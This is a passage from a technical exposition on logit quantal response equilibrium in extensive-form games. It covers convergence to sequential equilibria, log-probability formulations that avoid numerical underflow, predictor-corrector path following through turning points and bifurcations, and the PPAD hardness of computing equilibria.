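In the AQRE, the probability of Accept goes to 1, whereas in the normal-form model it rises slightly and then falls back to 1/2. The incumbent becomes more precise in the normal-form model too, but the payoff difference it responds to shrinks faster. Entering gives the entrant at least 1 less than staying out, so the probability of entry, x, is below exp(−λ), and λx is below λexp(−λ), which goes to zero.

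The proof fails at this step for the normal-form model. Suppose play reaches an information set with probability π, and b is better than a by δ once it does. If the player there moves only once, as here, the probability of a relative to b is exp(−λπδ) instead of exp(−λδ). This ratio goes to zero only if λπ grows without limit, and π usually falls much too fast for that when play reaches the information set through a mistake that lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

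The normal-form limit, Out with an even split between Accept and Fight, is a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential one. It is not even subgame perfect, a weaker requirement, because the incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame in which an even split is not optimal. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) proves that every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. In Selten's horse, normal-form noise could sustain the wrong first move by player 1. Here only the incumbent's plan is wrong, and the entrant still behaves correctly, so the error is not visible in the outcome.

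Adding a second kind of mistake can repair the normal-form model. If the entrant enters with probability at least η whatever the payoffs, the incumbent gains at least η by planning Accept, and the probability of Accept goes to 1 as λ rises. We can then let η go to zero. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a perturbed version of the logit model that always leads to normal-form perfect equilibria. These are limits of play in which players make small mistakes in choosing whole plans, not single actions. Normal-form perfection rules out Fight in the entry game. The number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree, which makes direct computation impractical in larger games, so the paper reformulates the problem in terms of sequences of actions. But normal-form perfection does not in general guarantee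 a sequential equilibrium when players move more than once.

The even split is also a sequential equilibrium of a different tree, in which the incumbent must choose between Accept and Fight without seeing whether the other firm has entered. Its single information set then contains a point after Out and a point after In, so the incumbent learns nothing from reaching it. The AQRE equations become the normal-form equations, and their limit is Out with an even split. The theorem still holds, because Accept and Fight are equally good at this information set if entry has probability zero. But the limit isn't trembling-hand perfect, because Fight is worse than Accept whenever entry has positive probability, and a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium would therefore give Fight probability zero.

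Cao and Dang's characterisation of sequential equilibrium explains the gap. They define an ε-perfect γ-sequential equilibrium as a totally mixed assessment in which any action worse than another by more than γ has probability at most ε. They prove sequential equilibria are exactly the limits of such assessments as first ε and then γ goes to zero. A logit AQRE meets the definition with ε = exp(−λγ). Selten's trembling-hand concept sets γ to zero from the start, so even the smallest disadvantage must make an action rare. Logit noise does not make an action rare when its disadvantage shrinks faster than 1/λ.

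### How fast the limit arrives

If an action is worse than the best one by δ in the limit, its probability falls roughly like exp(−λδ). Small changes elsewhere in the game do not alter this rate. For example, if the payoff difference at finite precision λ is δ + c/λ, the probability is about exp(−c) times exp(−λδ).

Convergence is much slower where a player randomises in the limit. Suppose a player chooses two actions with probabilities p and q that both stay positive. Taking logarithms in the logit formula gives

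v(a) − v(b) = ln(p/q)/λ.

In the limit the player must be indifferent, but at any finite λ, unequal probabilities require unequal payoffs. The other players' behaviour must produce this difference, so their probabilities typically deviate from their limiting values by order 1/λ.

The lopsided matching pennies game, with its Nash equilibrium at t = 0.5 for Top and r = 0.9 for Right, shows this. Rearranged in the same way, its logit conditions are

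2t − 1 = ln(r/(1 − r))/λ and 9 − 10r = ln(t/(1 − t))/λ.

As r approaches 0.9, the logarithm in Column's condition approaches ln 9, so t is about 0.5 + 1.1/λ. Row's error is thus what makes Column choose Right nine times as often as Left. The following table compares it with the incumbent's probability of fighting in the entry game's AQRE:

| λ | Error in t | Error in r | Probability of Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
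| 10 | 0.107 | 0.0044 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 0.0110 | 0.000044 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1000 | 0.00110 | 0.00000044 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

Multiplying the precision λ by ten gives one more correct decimal place for t. The error in r falls faster, like 1/λ², so the 1/λ rate is typical but not universal. Row's limiting mixture is even, so ln(t/(1 − t)) goes to zero. The payoff difference is this logarithm divided by λ, so it shrinks faster than 1/λ.

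Published computations fit this pattern. Cao and Dang solved two games with Gambit, a software package for game theory, and with their own program for Turocy's equations. Each game has a single sequential equilibrium, in which two players randomise. In one game, the exact probabilities are 2/7, or 0.285714, and 1/8. Gambit found 0.284830 and 0.125367, while their program found 0.284789 and 0.125384. Gambit's errors are both about 96 percent as large as the other program's in this game, and both about 54 percent as large in the second. Errors proportional to 1/λ would differ by a common factor like this if the programs stopped at different values of λ. Cao and Dang don't report the final values of λ, so we can't confirm the exact rate from these figures. They took the errors as a sign that the method has difficulty reaching the desired accuracy, which slow convergence at mixed choices would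 explain.

An action's probability can go to zero even if the action becomes as good as the alternatives in the limit. Suppose two drivers each choose between a wide road and a narrow one. Both roads are worth 0, except that each driver loses 1 if both take the narrow road. In the symmetric AQRE, each driver takes the narrow road with a probability y that satisfies y = ln((1 − y)/y)/λ. The expected loss from taking the narrow road is also y, so it shrinks as the other driver becomes less likely to take that road. At λ = 100, y is 0.034, and at λ = 1000 it is 0.0052, so y goes to zero more slowly than 1/λ.

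### What does not follow from the theorem

By the theorem, limits of AQREs are sequential equilibria, but many sequential equilibria are not such limits. If a player has a single choice between two actions that give the same payoff, every mixture of the two is a sequential equilibrium. The logit formula gives each action probability 1/2 at every λ, so only the even mixture is a limit. Different sequences of AQREs in the same game may also have different limits, and McKelvey and Palfrey use a separate argument to select one of them in almost all games.

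An AQRE at a particular finite λ also need not be close to a sequential equilibrium. The bound exp(−λδ/2) holds from some point in the sequence onwards, but the proof does not determine where that point is. If the incumbent in the entry game preferred Accept by only 0.001 instead of 1, it would still fight with probability 0.475 at λ = 100. Raising λ can even move play further from the limit, as it does in the centipede game when λ is low.

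## Writing the equilibrium equations in log-probabilities

The limit theorem does not specify how large λ has to be, so a program must be able to keep raising it. In the lopsided matching pennies game, the error in Row's probability of Top is about 1.1/λ, so six correct decimal places require a λ above 2 million. But at λ = 800, a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 already has a probability of about exp(−800), or 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁸, which is too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number.

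Most numerical programs use double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits and can hold positive numbers as small as about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, or exp(−744). The computer rounds anything much smaller to zero, which is called underflow. Underflow does no harm when the program adds the tiny number to a much larger one. But a belief at an information set that play almost never reaches is a ratio of tiny probabilities, and if they all round to zero, the belief becomes 0/0.

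Turocy removed this obstacle by working with the logarithms of the action probabilities, which made it "numerically feasible and practical" to compute AQREs at high precision.

### A game with a cheap mistake and an expensive one

Player 1 chooses Out, M or R. Out ends the game. Otherwise player 2 chooses Left or Right, knowing only that player 1 did not choose Out.

| Course of play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
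|---|---|---|
| Out | 2 | 0 |
| M, Left | 1 | 1 |
| M, Right | 1 | 0 |
| R, Left | 0 | 0 |
| R, Right | 0 | 3 |

Player 1's payoffs do not depend on player 2, so the logit formula gives player 1's probabilities directly. Those of Out, M and R are proportional to exp(2λ), exp(λ) and 1. Player 2's belief in M is therefore

μ = exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ)).

Player 2 gets μ from Left and 3(1 − μ) from Right, so prefers Left if μ is above 3/4. That happens when exp(λ) is above 3, that is, when λ is above ln 3 (about 1.10).

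| λ | Probability of M | Probability of R | Belief in M | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.731 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 800 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁹⁵ | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The probabilities of both mistakes go to zero as λ grows, but R's falls much faster because R lowers player 1's payoff by twice as much as M does. In the limit, player 2 is certain that player 1 played M, and chooses Left. Any belief is consistent here, so there are also sequential equilibria in which player 2 thinks R likely enough to choose Right. If R and M lowered player 1's payoff by the same amount, player 2's belief would stay at 1/2 for every λ, and player 2 would choose Right in the limit.

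A program that stores the probabilities themselves fails in the last row of the table. The probabilities of both mistakes have underflowed to zero, so calculating the belief divides zero by zero and produces an error value, which spreads to player 2's payoffs and choice. Between about λ = 373 and λ = 745, only the probability of R rounds to zero, and the program calculates a belief in M of exactly 1, which is correct to 16 digits.

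At λ = 800, the logarithms of the two probabilities are very close to −800 and −1600, which a computer can store easily. Their difference is 800, so M is exp(800) times as likely as R. The belief in M is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−800)), which the computer correctly rounds to 1.

In a deeper tree, underflow starts at a lower precision λ because the probability of a course of play is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If play reaches an information set only after five mistakes that each lower the mover's payoff by 1, the probability of reaching it is about exp(−5λ), which underflows once λ passes 149.

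### Errors that probabilities hide

A program that works with probabilities can accept a wrong profile long before anything underflows. Suppose it accepts a profile as an AQRE if the two sides of every logit equation agree to within 10⁻¹⁰, and at λ = 50 we swap the correct probabilities of M and R. Player 2 now believes that R was played and responds by choosing Right. No equation is off by more than 2 × 10⁻²², so the program accepts the profile, although player 2 does the opposite of what the AQRE prescribes. The mistake is obvious in logarithms, because the log-probability of M is −100 when it should be −50.

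An error in a log-probability is a relative error in the probability. If a log-probability is off by 0.001, the probability is off by about 0.1 percent, whether it is 0.3 or 10⁻³⁰⁰. Beliefs depend on ratios of probabilities, so relative errors are the ones that matter.

Probabilities also have to stay between 0 and 1, and an algorithm that improves a guess step by step can overshoot these limits. Bland warns in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a chapter on programming these models, that for some games the algorithm will try "probabilities" below zero or above one. If the current guess is 0.0005, a correction of −0.001 makes it negative. Using logarithms prevents negative values, because exp(ρ) is positive for every number ρ. A trial value can still exceed 1, but one of the equations then corrects it.

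### Turocy's system of equations

Write ρ(a | h) for the logarithm of p(a | h), the probability of action a at information set h. Taking logarithms turns the relative odds of two actions in the logit formula into a difference. Cao and Dang write out Turocy's system in this form, with one action a₀ at each information set as a reference:

ρ(a₀ | h) − ρ(a | h) = λ(v(a₀) − v(a)) for every other action a at h,

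Σ exp(ρ(a | h)) = 1, summed over all actions at h.

Here v(a) is the conditional payoff of a when everyone plays the probabilities exp(ρ). The first line fixes only the ratios between the probabilities at h, since adding the same number to every ρ at h leaves the differences between them unchanged. The second line fixes their scale by requiring the probabilities to sum to one.

Any action can serve as the reference. Bland and Turocy compare each action with the next one on the list, which gives the same solutions. They write the system for normal-form games and note that their method applies equally to the agent version. Other noise models need only a small change. For the power version of Luce's rule, Bland's chapter has the logarithms of the payoffs on the right-hand side in place of the payoffs themselves, which requires the payoffs to be positive.

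An information set with n actions contributes n − 1 difference equations and one adding-up equation, so a game with m actions in total has m equations. It has m + 1 unknowns, which are the log-probability of each action and λ. Selten's horse, for example, has 6 equations and 7 unknowns. Because there is one more unknown than there are equations, the solutions typically form curves, and one of these curves leads from random play towards a sequential equilibrium.

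Beliefs follow from the log-probabilities, so they add no unknowns, and the number of equations does not depend on how many nodes each information set contains. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each adds 40 log-probabilities, whereas the normal form would need over a million plans for that player.

For the game with Out, M and R, the system has five equations:

- ρ(Out) − ρ(M) = λ
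- ρ(Out) − ρ(R) = 2λ
- exp(ρ(Out)) + exp(ρ(M)) + exp(ρ(R)) = 1
- ρ(Left) − ρ(Right) = λ(4μ − 3), where μ = 1/(1 + exp(ρ(R) − ρ(M)))
- exp(ρ(Left)) + exp(ρ(Right)) = 1

The first two are straight lines in λ, although the probabilities of M and R follow curves. Bland and Turocy point out that this always happens when a player's payoffs do not depend on anyone else's behaviour. An algorithm that extends the log-probabilities in a straight line from one value of λ to the next gets their differences exactly right and has only the adding-up equation left to correct. The fourth equation is curved because μ changes with λ, but μ soon settles near 1, after which the equation is almost a straight line too.

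One could also square the error in each equation and look for a profile that makes the sum of the squares zero. Sample programs in a 2016 book by Goeree and co-authors do this for logit equilibria. Bland and Turocy advise against it because doing so roughly squares the condition number, which measures how strongly a calculation magnifies small errors. If the original equations magnify errors by a factor of 10⁸, which is tolerable in double precision, the sum of squares magnifies them by about 10¹⁶, which can leave no correct digits.

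### From log-probabilities to beliefs and payoffs

Evaluating the equations requires the conditional payoffs, which depend on the beliefs. A program can compute both with one forward and one backward pass through the tree.

For each point x, the forward pass computes r(x), the logarithm of the probability that play reaches x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all the moves that lead to x, so r(x) is the sum of their log-probabilities. Chance moves, such as the deal of a card, contribute the logarithms of their fixed probabilities.

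Bayes' rule then gives the belief in x as exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r(y)) over all points y in the same information set. Calculated literally, this would underflow again. The standard remedy is to find the largest r in the information set, call it r*, and subtract it from all the others first:

μ(x) = exp(r(x) − r*) / Σ exp(r(y) − r*).

Subtracting r* divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the belief does not change. The largest term in the sum is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot round to zero. Other terms may still underflow, but only if they are too small to affect the result.

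A player might be at either of two points, one reached by a single mistake with log-probability −801 and the other by two mistakes with log-probability −400 each. A computer can store exp(−400), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, but it rounds both exp(−801) and exp(−400) × exp(−400) to zero, so computing beliefs directly from the probabilities would give 0/0. Adding the log-probabilities along each path instead gives −801 and −800. Subtracting the larger sum, −800, from both leaves −1 and 0, whose exponentials are 0.368 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives beliefs of 0.269 and 0.731.

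In the backward pass, the program computes each player's expected payoff from every point onwards, starting from the payoffs at the endings. At each earlier point, it averages the values of the next points, weighted by the probabilities exp(ρ). The conditional payoff of an action is the average value of the points it leads to from each point in the information set, weighted by the beliefs.

Logarithms are unnecessary in this step and are undefined for negative payoffs. A move with probability exp(−800) contributes almost nothing to an average, so its probability can safely be rounded to zero. Double precision leaves an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ in a payoff near 1. Even at λ = 2 million, this error shifts a log-probability by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

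Cao and Dang also give a formula for the conditional payoff without beliefs. It sums the payoffs at all endings that follow the action, weighted by their probabilities given that the player takes it, and divides by the probability of reaching the information set. For any totally mixed profile, this agrees with the formula that uses beliefs. But at λ = 800 it gives 0/0 for player 2 in the game with Out, M and R, because play reaches the information set so rarely that the probability rounds to zero. The program therefore has to do the division while the probabilities are still logarithms.

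No transformation helps if an information set can be reached only through a chance move with probability zero. Even totally mixed strategies then reach the set with probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define beliefs there. The modeller has to remove such a branch.

### The price of the transformation

As λ rises, the probability of an action whose payoff is δ below the best action's in the limit approaches zero, so its logarithm falls without bound, roughly like −λδ. Cao and Dang object that the solution path is therefore unbounded. Methods of this kind usually come with a proof that the path leads to an equilibrium, and the general approach Cao and Dang describe for such proofs requires a bounded set of solutions. Their own method replaces the logarithm with a variable that stays bounded.

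In theory, this objection matters little for Turocy's system. The probabilities and beliefs that the program recovers from the logarithms lie between 0 and 1, so the limit theorem still applies to them. The logarithms also do not become too large to store, since a log-probability of −2 million is as easy to store as one of −2.

The practical drawback is the length of the path. In the game with Out, M and R, each increase of λ by 1 eventually lowers ρ(M) by 1, ρ(R) by 2 and ρ(Right) by 1, so the path grows by √(1 + 1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.6, for each unit of λ. Bland and Turocy mention replacing λ with λ/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. This would bound the path if the other coordinates were probabilities, but the log-probabilities of vanishing actions would still go to minus infinity.

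How far the log-probabilities fall as λ grows depends on the game. They stay finite for actions that keep a positive probability in the limit. In the game with the wide and narrow roads, where the narrow road becomes as good as the wide one in the limit, the narrow road's log-probability is only about −5.3 at λ = 1000. At the same λ, an action whose payoff is 1 lower than the best action's has a log-probability of about −1000. Since the path has no last point, a program has to stop at some finite λ and return an approximation.

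## Following the path from random play to precise play

Although the log-probability equations hold at every λ, solving them directly at a large λ tends to fail, because the usual methods need a good first guess and no such guess is available at large λ.

### Why not solve at a large λ directly?

The simplest approach is repeated substitution, which starts with a guessed profile, calculates everyone's payoffs, replaces the guess with the logit responses to those payoffs, and repeats. Bland and Turocy note that this works when λ is small enough but is not guaranteed to work otherwise. In the lopsided matching pennies game, it stops working at a λ of about 1.66.

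At λ = 10, the equilibrium of that game has Row playing Top with probability 0.61 and Column playing Right with probability 0.90. Repeated substitution starting from even mixtures never reaches it. Row switches almost entirely to Top, so Column switches to Right, then Row to Bottom and Column to Left, which sends Row back to Top, and the cycle repeats. Starting close to the equilibrium doesn't help either, because every two substitutions multiply a small error by about 45. *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory* classifies equilibria by whether such errors grow, so this one would be unstable under its classification.

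Minimising the sum of the squared errors in the equations avoids the cycling. But besides magnifying rounding errors, it can stop at a profile that isn't a solution. Suppose four people decide separately whether to pay 1 to join a project, which returns 9 to each of them if all four join and nothing otherwise. If each of the others joins with probability x, joining is worth 9x³ − 1 and staying out is worth 0. In every logit equilibrium of this game all four join with the same probability, so the equilibria are the solutions of

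ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(9x³ − 1).

At λ = 0.44 the only solution is x = 0.95. A program that starts at x = 0.5 and keeps reducing the squared error stops at x = 0.59. The two sides of the equation still differ by 0.009 there, but a small move in either direction increases the difference.

Even a solver that succeeds may find the wrong solution. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) gives the example of Asymmetric Chicken, a two-player game with three logit equilibria at λ = 1.5. The first player chooses Up with probability 0.18, 0.93 or 0.99, depending on the equilibrium. Which equilibrium a solver returns depends on its first guess, and the solution alone doesn't show whether it is the one that connects to random play.

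The problem is easy at λ = 0, where the only solution is for everyone to choose uniformly at random. If λ rises slightly, the solution usually changes only slightly, so the old solution is a good guess for the new one. This is called a homotopy or continuation method, which starts with the solution to an easy problem and tracks it as the problem gradually changes into the hard one.

### The shape of the set of solutions

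A game with m actions gives m equations in m + 1 unknowns, the log-probabilities and λ. If the equations are independent to first order at a solution, then by the implicit function theorem the solutions near it form a single smooth curve. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that this holds for almost all choices of payoffs.

The principal branch is the curve that starts at uniform play with λ = 0. In a generic game, it must continue to arbitrarily large λ. It can't stop at a finite λ, because a smooth curve of solutions passes through every point it reaches. It can't return to λ = 0, because the only solution there is the one it started from. It also can't continue forever with λ bounded, because the log-probabilities would then be bounded too, and an endless curve of this kind doesn't fit in a bounded region. Any assessment that the branch approaches as λ grows without limit is a sequential equilibrium.

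None of this requires λ to rise all the way. In the project game, we can choose x and solve the equation for λ, which gives the principal branch from start to finish:

| Probability of joining | λ |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.403 |
| 0.60 | 0.430 |
| 0.70 | 0.406 |
| 0.83 | 0.382 |
| 0.90 | 0.395 |
| 0.95 | 0.438 |
| 0.99 | 0.594 |

As x rises from 0.5 towards 1, λ climbs to 0.430, falls back to 0.382, and then keeps rising. The points where λ changes direction are called turning points. For each λ between 0.382 and 0.430, the branch passes through three equilibria. At λ = 0.40, for example, they are at x = 0.55, 0.72 and 0.91.

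A program that only increases λ loses the curve at the first turning point. Just above λ = 0.430, the solution near x = 0.60 no longer exists, and the only one left is at x = 0.94. The program therefore needs a measure of progress that keeps increasing while λ rises and falls, such as arc length, which is the distance travelled along the curve with λ and all the log-probabilities as coordinates.

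The project game also has a second branch, which connects a Nash equilibrium in which everyone joins with probability 0.48 to one in which nobody joins. Along this branch, λ falls from infinity to 0.956, where x is about 0.40, then rises back to infinity. Bland and Turocy explain that branches other than the principal one connect pairs of limiting equilibria in this way, so each must have at least one turning point. A path-following program that starts from uniform play never reaches these branches, so tracing one requires a starting point on it. In *Computing logit Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Bland suggests starting close to a known Nash equilibrium at a large λ and working backwards.

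Curves of solutions can cross in the exceptional games that the generic result leaves out. Such a crossing is called a bifurcation. Bland and Turocy warn that these games are not rare in practice, since people who write down games like symmetry and round numbers. In the battle of the sexes, for example, a couple wants to spend the evening together but each person prefers a different event. If going to the same event is worth 2 to the person who prefers it and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth 0 to both, the principal branch reaches a crossing at λ = 1.37, where each person chooses their own favourite with probability 0.58. The curve that continues straight ahead leads to the equilibrium in which each person chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3, and the crossing curve leads to the two equilibria in which they go to the same event for certain.

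### The algorithm step by step

A predictor-corrector method traces a curve by stepping along the tangent and then using Newton's method to return to the curve. Let y be the list of all log-probabilities followed by λ, and let H(y) be the list of errors in the m equations, so that H(y) = 0 on the curve. The method uses the Jacobian J(y), a table of derivatives with one row for each equation and one column for each unknown.

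For the equation that compares action a with the reference action a₀ at the same information set, the error is

ρ(a₀) − ρ(a) − λ(v(a₀) − v(a)).

The equation comparing a₀ with a has derivative −(v(a₀) − v(a)) with respect to λ. Its derivative with respect to the log-probability of any action b in the game is −λ times the derivative of v(a₀) − v(a) with respect to that log-probability, plus 1 if b is a₀ and minus 1 if b is a. The derivative of an adding-up equation with respect to the log-probability of each action at its information set is that action's probability, and all its other derivatives are zero.

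The program then works as follows.

1. **Start.** Set λ to 0 and every log-probability to −ln n, where n is the number of actions at that information set. Choose a step length s, such as 0.03.
2. **Tangent.** Calculate J(y) and find a vector t of length 1 with J(y)t = 0. Moving a short distance along t leaves every equation true to first order.
3. **Orientation.** Both t and −t meet this condition. At the first step, take the one that increases λ. Later, take the one that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the previous tangent, which means that their dot product is positive.
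4. **Predictor.** Set z = y + st.
5. **Corrector.** Replace z with z − J⁺H(z), where J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ and J is the Jacobian at z. This is Newton's method for a system with one more unknown than equations. Of all the changes that would remove the errors to first order, it makes the smallest. Repeat it a few times.
6. **Acceptance.** If every error is now below a small tolerance, and the tangent at z points in nearly the same direction as the tangent at y, accept z as the new y. Otherwise discard z, halve s and return to the predictor.
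7. **Step length.** If the corrector converged quickly, make s a little larger. If it struggled, make s smaller. Go back to step 2.

The program repeats this until the profile is close enough to an equilibrium.

Turning points need no special treatment here. As the path approaches a turning point, the λ-component of the tangent shrinks to zero and then changes sign, and the orientation rule keeps the program moving forward along the path. The corrector adjusts λ along with everything else, so it isn't restricted to a λ where no solution exists. Bland's simpler teaching code, written in R, steps through a fixed list of λ values and corrects only the log-probabilities. This works for the matching pennies game it solves, but it would lose the curve at λ = 0.43 in the project game.

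The orientation rule also matters at a bifurcation. Some programs use the sign of a determinant to choose between t and −t, but that sign flips when the path goes through a crossing. The program then turns back through the crossing, reverses again and gets stuck there. Bland and Turocy call this a common bug in home-made code. If the program checks for the reversal, it usually continues straight through the crossing.

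Established software has also had trouble with crossings. Gambit's path follower stalled at a bifurcation and reported the point where it stopped as a Nash equilibrium. In 2026 AndresFerCervell proposed a change, in *Fix #492*, that nudges the path off the crossing. With the other fixes submitted alongside it, 7 of 196 test games that had previously failed worked. Turocy commented that the new nudge would change the program's behaviour in games with a bifurcation, since a nudge can determine which curve the program follows.

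The acceptance test guards against jumping between parts of the solution set. If two stretches of curve pass close together, a long predictor step can end nearer to the wrong one, and Newton's method then converges to it normally, so convergence doesn't reveal the jump. Comparing the two tangents catches many such jumps, and general-purpose software such as GetFEM's *Numerical continuation and bifurcation* routine also checks the angle between tangents. *Mixed precision path tracking for polynomial homotopy continuation* (Timme, 2021) gives a stricter method for systems of polynomial equations. It rejects a prediction unless Newton's method is already converging rapidly from it, and it sets the step length partly by the distance to the nearest singularity. The logit equations contain exponentials, so Timme's method does not apply to them directly, but shorter steps reduce the risk of jumping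 in any system.

Small errors do not build up along the path, because the corrector works from the equations themselves at every step. The intermediate points therefore only have to be close enough to the curve for the next step to work.

### What the tangent predicts

Bland and Turocy explain the predictor by applying it to a decision problem, where payoffs do not depend on anyone else's behaviour. Differentiating the logit equations then gives

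rate of change of ρ(a) with λ = v(a) − v̄,

where v̄ is the average payoff at the current probabilities. Actions that do better than average become more likely, and actions that do worse become less likely. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, observed that this is the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. Here λ plays the part of time.

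Suppose the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, and the program steps from λ = 0 to λ = 1. Each log-probability starts at −1.10. The average payoff is 1, so the log-probabilities change at rates of 1, 0 and −1, and their predicted values are −0.10, −1.10 and −2.10. The differences between these values are correct, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.906, 0.333 and 0.123, add up to 1.362 instead of 1. Dividing each by 1.362 gives the correct probabilities, which are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

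The only error is in the total. Because the exponential function curves upwards, a straight-line prediction in log-probabilities always gives probabilities that add up to more than 1. Bland noticed the same pattern when plotting the predictor's output for a matching pennies game.

Bland and Turocy say that a single Newton step completes the rescaling, which is nearly true when the predictor step is short. For the long step above, with λ held at 1, successive Newton steps take the total from 1.362 to 1.044, 1.0009 and 1.0000004. Each correction roughly squares the remaining error, which is typical of Newton's method near a solution.

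In a game, the payoffs change along the path as well. For any two actions at the same information set, a small step changes the difference in log-probabilities by

(v(a₀) − v(a)) × (change in λ) + λ × (change in v(a₀) − v(a)).

In Bland and Turocy's terms, the payoff effect is the response to existing payoffs as players become more precise, and the strategic effect is the response to changes in other players' behaviour. At λ = 0 the strategic effect is zero, so the path always starts in the direction of better payoffs against random play.

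The strategic effect can become very strong in the project game. At x = 0.55, the payoff effect alone would raise the probability of joining by 0.12 per unit of λ. But when one person becomes more likely to join, joining becomes more attractive to the other three, and their responses make it more attractive to the first. This feedback multiplies the rate by 5.4, to 0.67. At the turning point the multiplier becomes infinite, so x can change while λ stays constant.

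The predictor treats the strategic effect as constant during each step. The program can therefore take long steps where the effect is nearly constant, but it has to take short ones where the effect changes quickly. The number of steps varies between games and between parts of the same path.

### How long the computation takes

The running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. The number of steps is often modest, even though the path is infinitely long, because the steps can grow along with λ. Gambit starts with a step of 0.03 in arc length and by default changes it by at most 10 percent at a time. Near the end of its published sample run, λ takes the values 735,615, 809,176, 890,094, 979,103 and 1,077,014. Each value is 10 percent larger than the last, so the program is lengthening its steps as fast as the default limit allows.

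In the game with Out, M and R, the path's arc length grows by about 2.6 for each unit of λ, so the path to λ = 1 million is about 2.6 million units long. Following it with a constant step of 0.03 would take 88 million steps. If the first step is 0.03 and each later step is 10 percent longer than the one before, it takes about 168 steps. With growing steps, the early part of the path, where behaviour is still changing, can account for much of the computation even though it is a tiny fraction of the length.

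In Bland and Turocy's experience with Gambit, most of the time per step goes into calculating expected payoffs and especially their derivatives, rather than into the linear algebra, which involves tables with about m rows and m columns. Every action has positive probability at finite λ, so the program can't skip any part of the game. If five players choose simultaneously from ten actions each, there are 100,000 possible outcomes to average over, while the Jacobian has only 50 rows. A sixth player adds 10 rows and multiplies the number of outcomes by ten. The derivatives take even longer than the payoffs because the program must calculate how the payoff of each action changes with the probability of every other player's actions.

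In a game tree, one forward and one backward pass give all the conditional payoffs, with computation roughly proportional to the size of the tree. A simple program could estimate the derivatives by changing one log-probability at a time and repeating both passes, which multiplies the computation by the number of actions in the game.

Some games don't require much of this work. When two players each choose once and simultaneously, the derivative of one player's payoff with respect to the other's probabilities is a fixed entry in the payoff table, so the program doesn't have to recalculate it. The same holds for two-player games in which each player first learns some private information, such as what an item at auction is worth to them. Bland and Turocy report that their sample code traces the path for a two-bidder auction with 50 types per bidder and 100 possible bids per type in about 20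 minutes on an ordinary computer. They give this example partly in reply to researchers who had treated such calculations as infeasible.

In some auctions most of the derivatives are zero as well. In a two-bidder auction where both bidders pay their own bid, win or lose, the payoff difference between two neighbouring bids depends only on how likely the opponent is to make one of those two bids. Code written for that auction can skip the other derivatives. This doesn't work when the winner pays the second-highest bid, because any lower bid could set the price.

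Where the structure doesn't help, the program can use an approximate Jacobian. The predictor only has to land close enough for the corrector to work, and the corrector still converges with slightly wrong derivatives, though more slowly. Bland and Turocy's code calculates the Jacobian once at the predicted point and reuses it for every correction in that step. Other variants update an old Jacobian using information from the last step. Each step then takes much less computation, but the predictions are worse, so the steps have to be shorter.

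### The worst case

Better code can't remove every obstacle, because finding an equilibrium is hard for any known method. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found such a method for computing a Nash equilibrium.

The standard evidence of hardness uses a class of problems called PPAD. The class is defined by a problem about a huge but finite set of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. A short program gives the neighbours of any point, and one end of one line is known. The task is to find any other end. One must exist because the line is finite, but with 2¹⁰⁰ points, walking along it could take longer than the age of the universe. PPAD contains every problem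 that can be quickly translated into this one. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD largely with Nash equilibrium in mind. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that more than a decade later, Papadimitriou, Constantinos Daskalakis and Paul Goldberg proved that finding a very close approximation to a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players, and that Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved the same for two.

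Accepting less accuracy helps only to a limited extent. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that no method can approximate an equilibrium to within ε in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

These results carry over to sequential equilibrium. A tree can represent any two-player game with simultaneous moves if the second player doesn't see the first player's choice. Play always reaches both information sets, so Bayes' rule determines every belief and the sequential equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. A fast general method for finding sequential equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria of these two-player games quickly.

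The path-following method searches for a specific equilibrium, the one at the end of the principal branch, rather than for any equilibrium. In the picture with arrows, this corresponds to finding the other end of the line that starts at the known point. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe such problems are much harder than those in PPAD.

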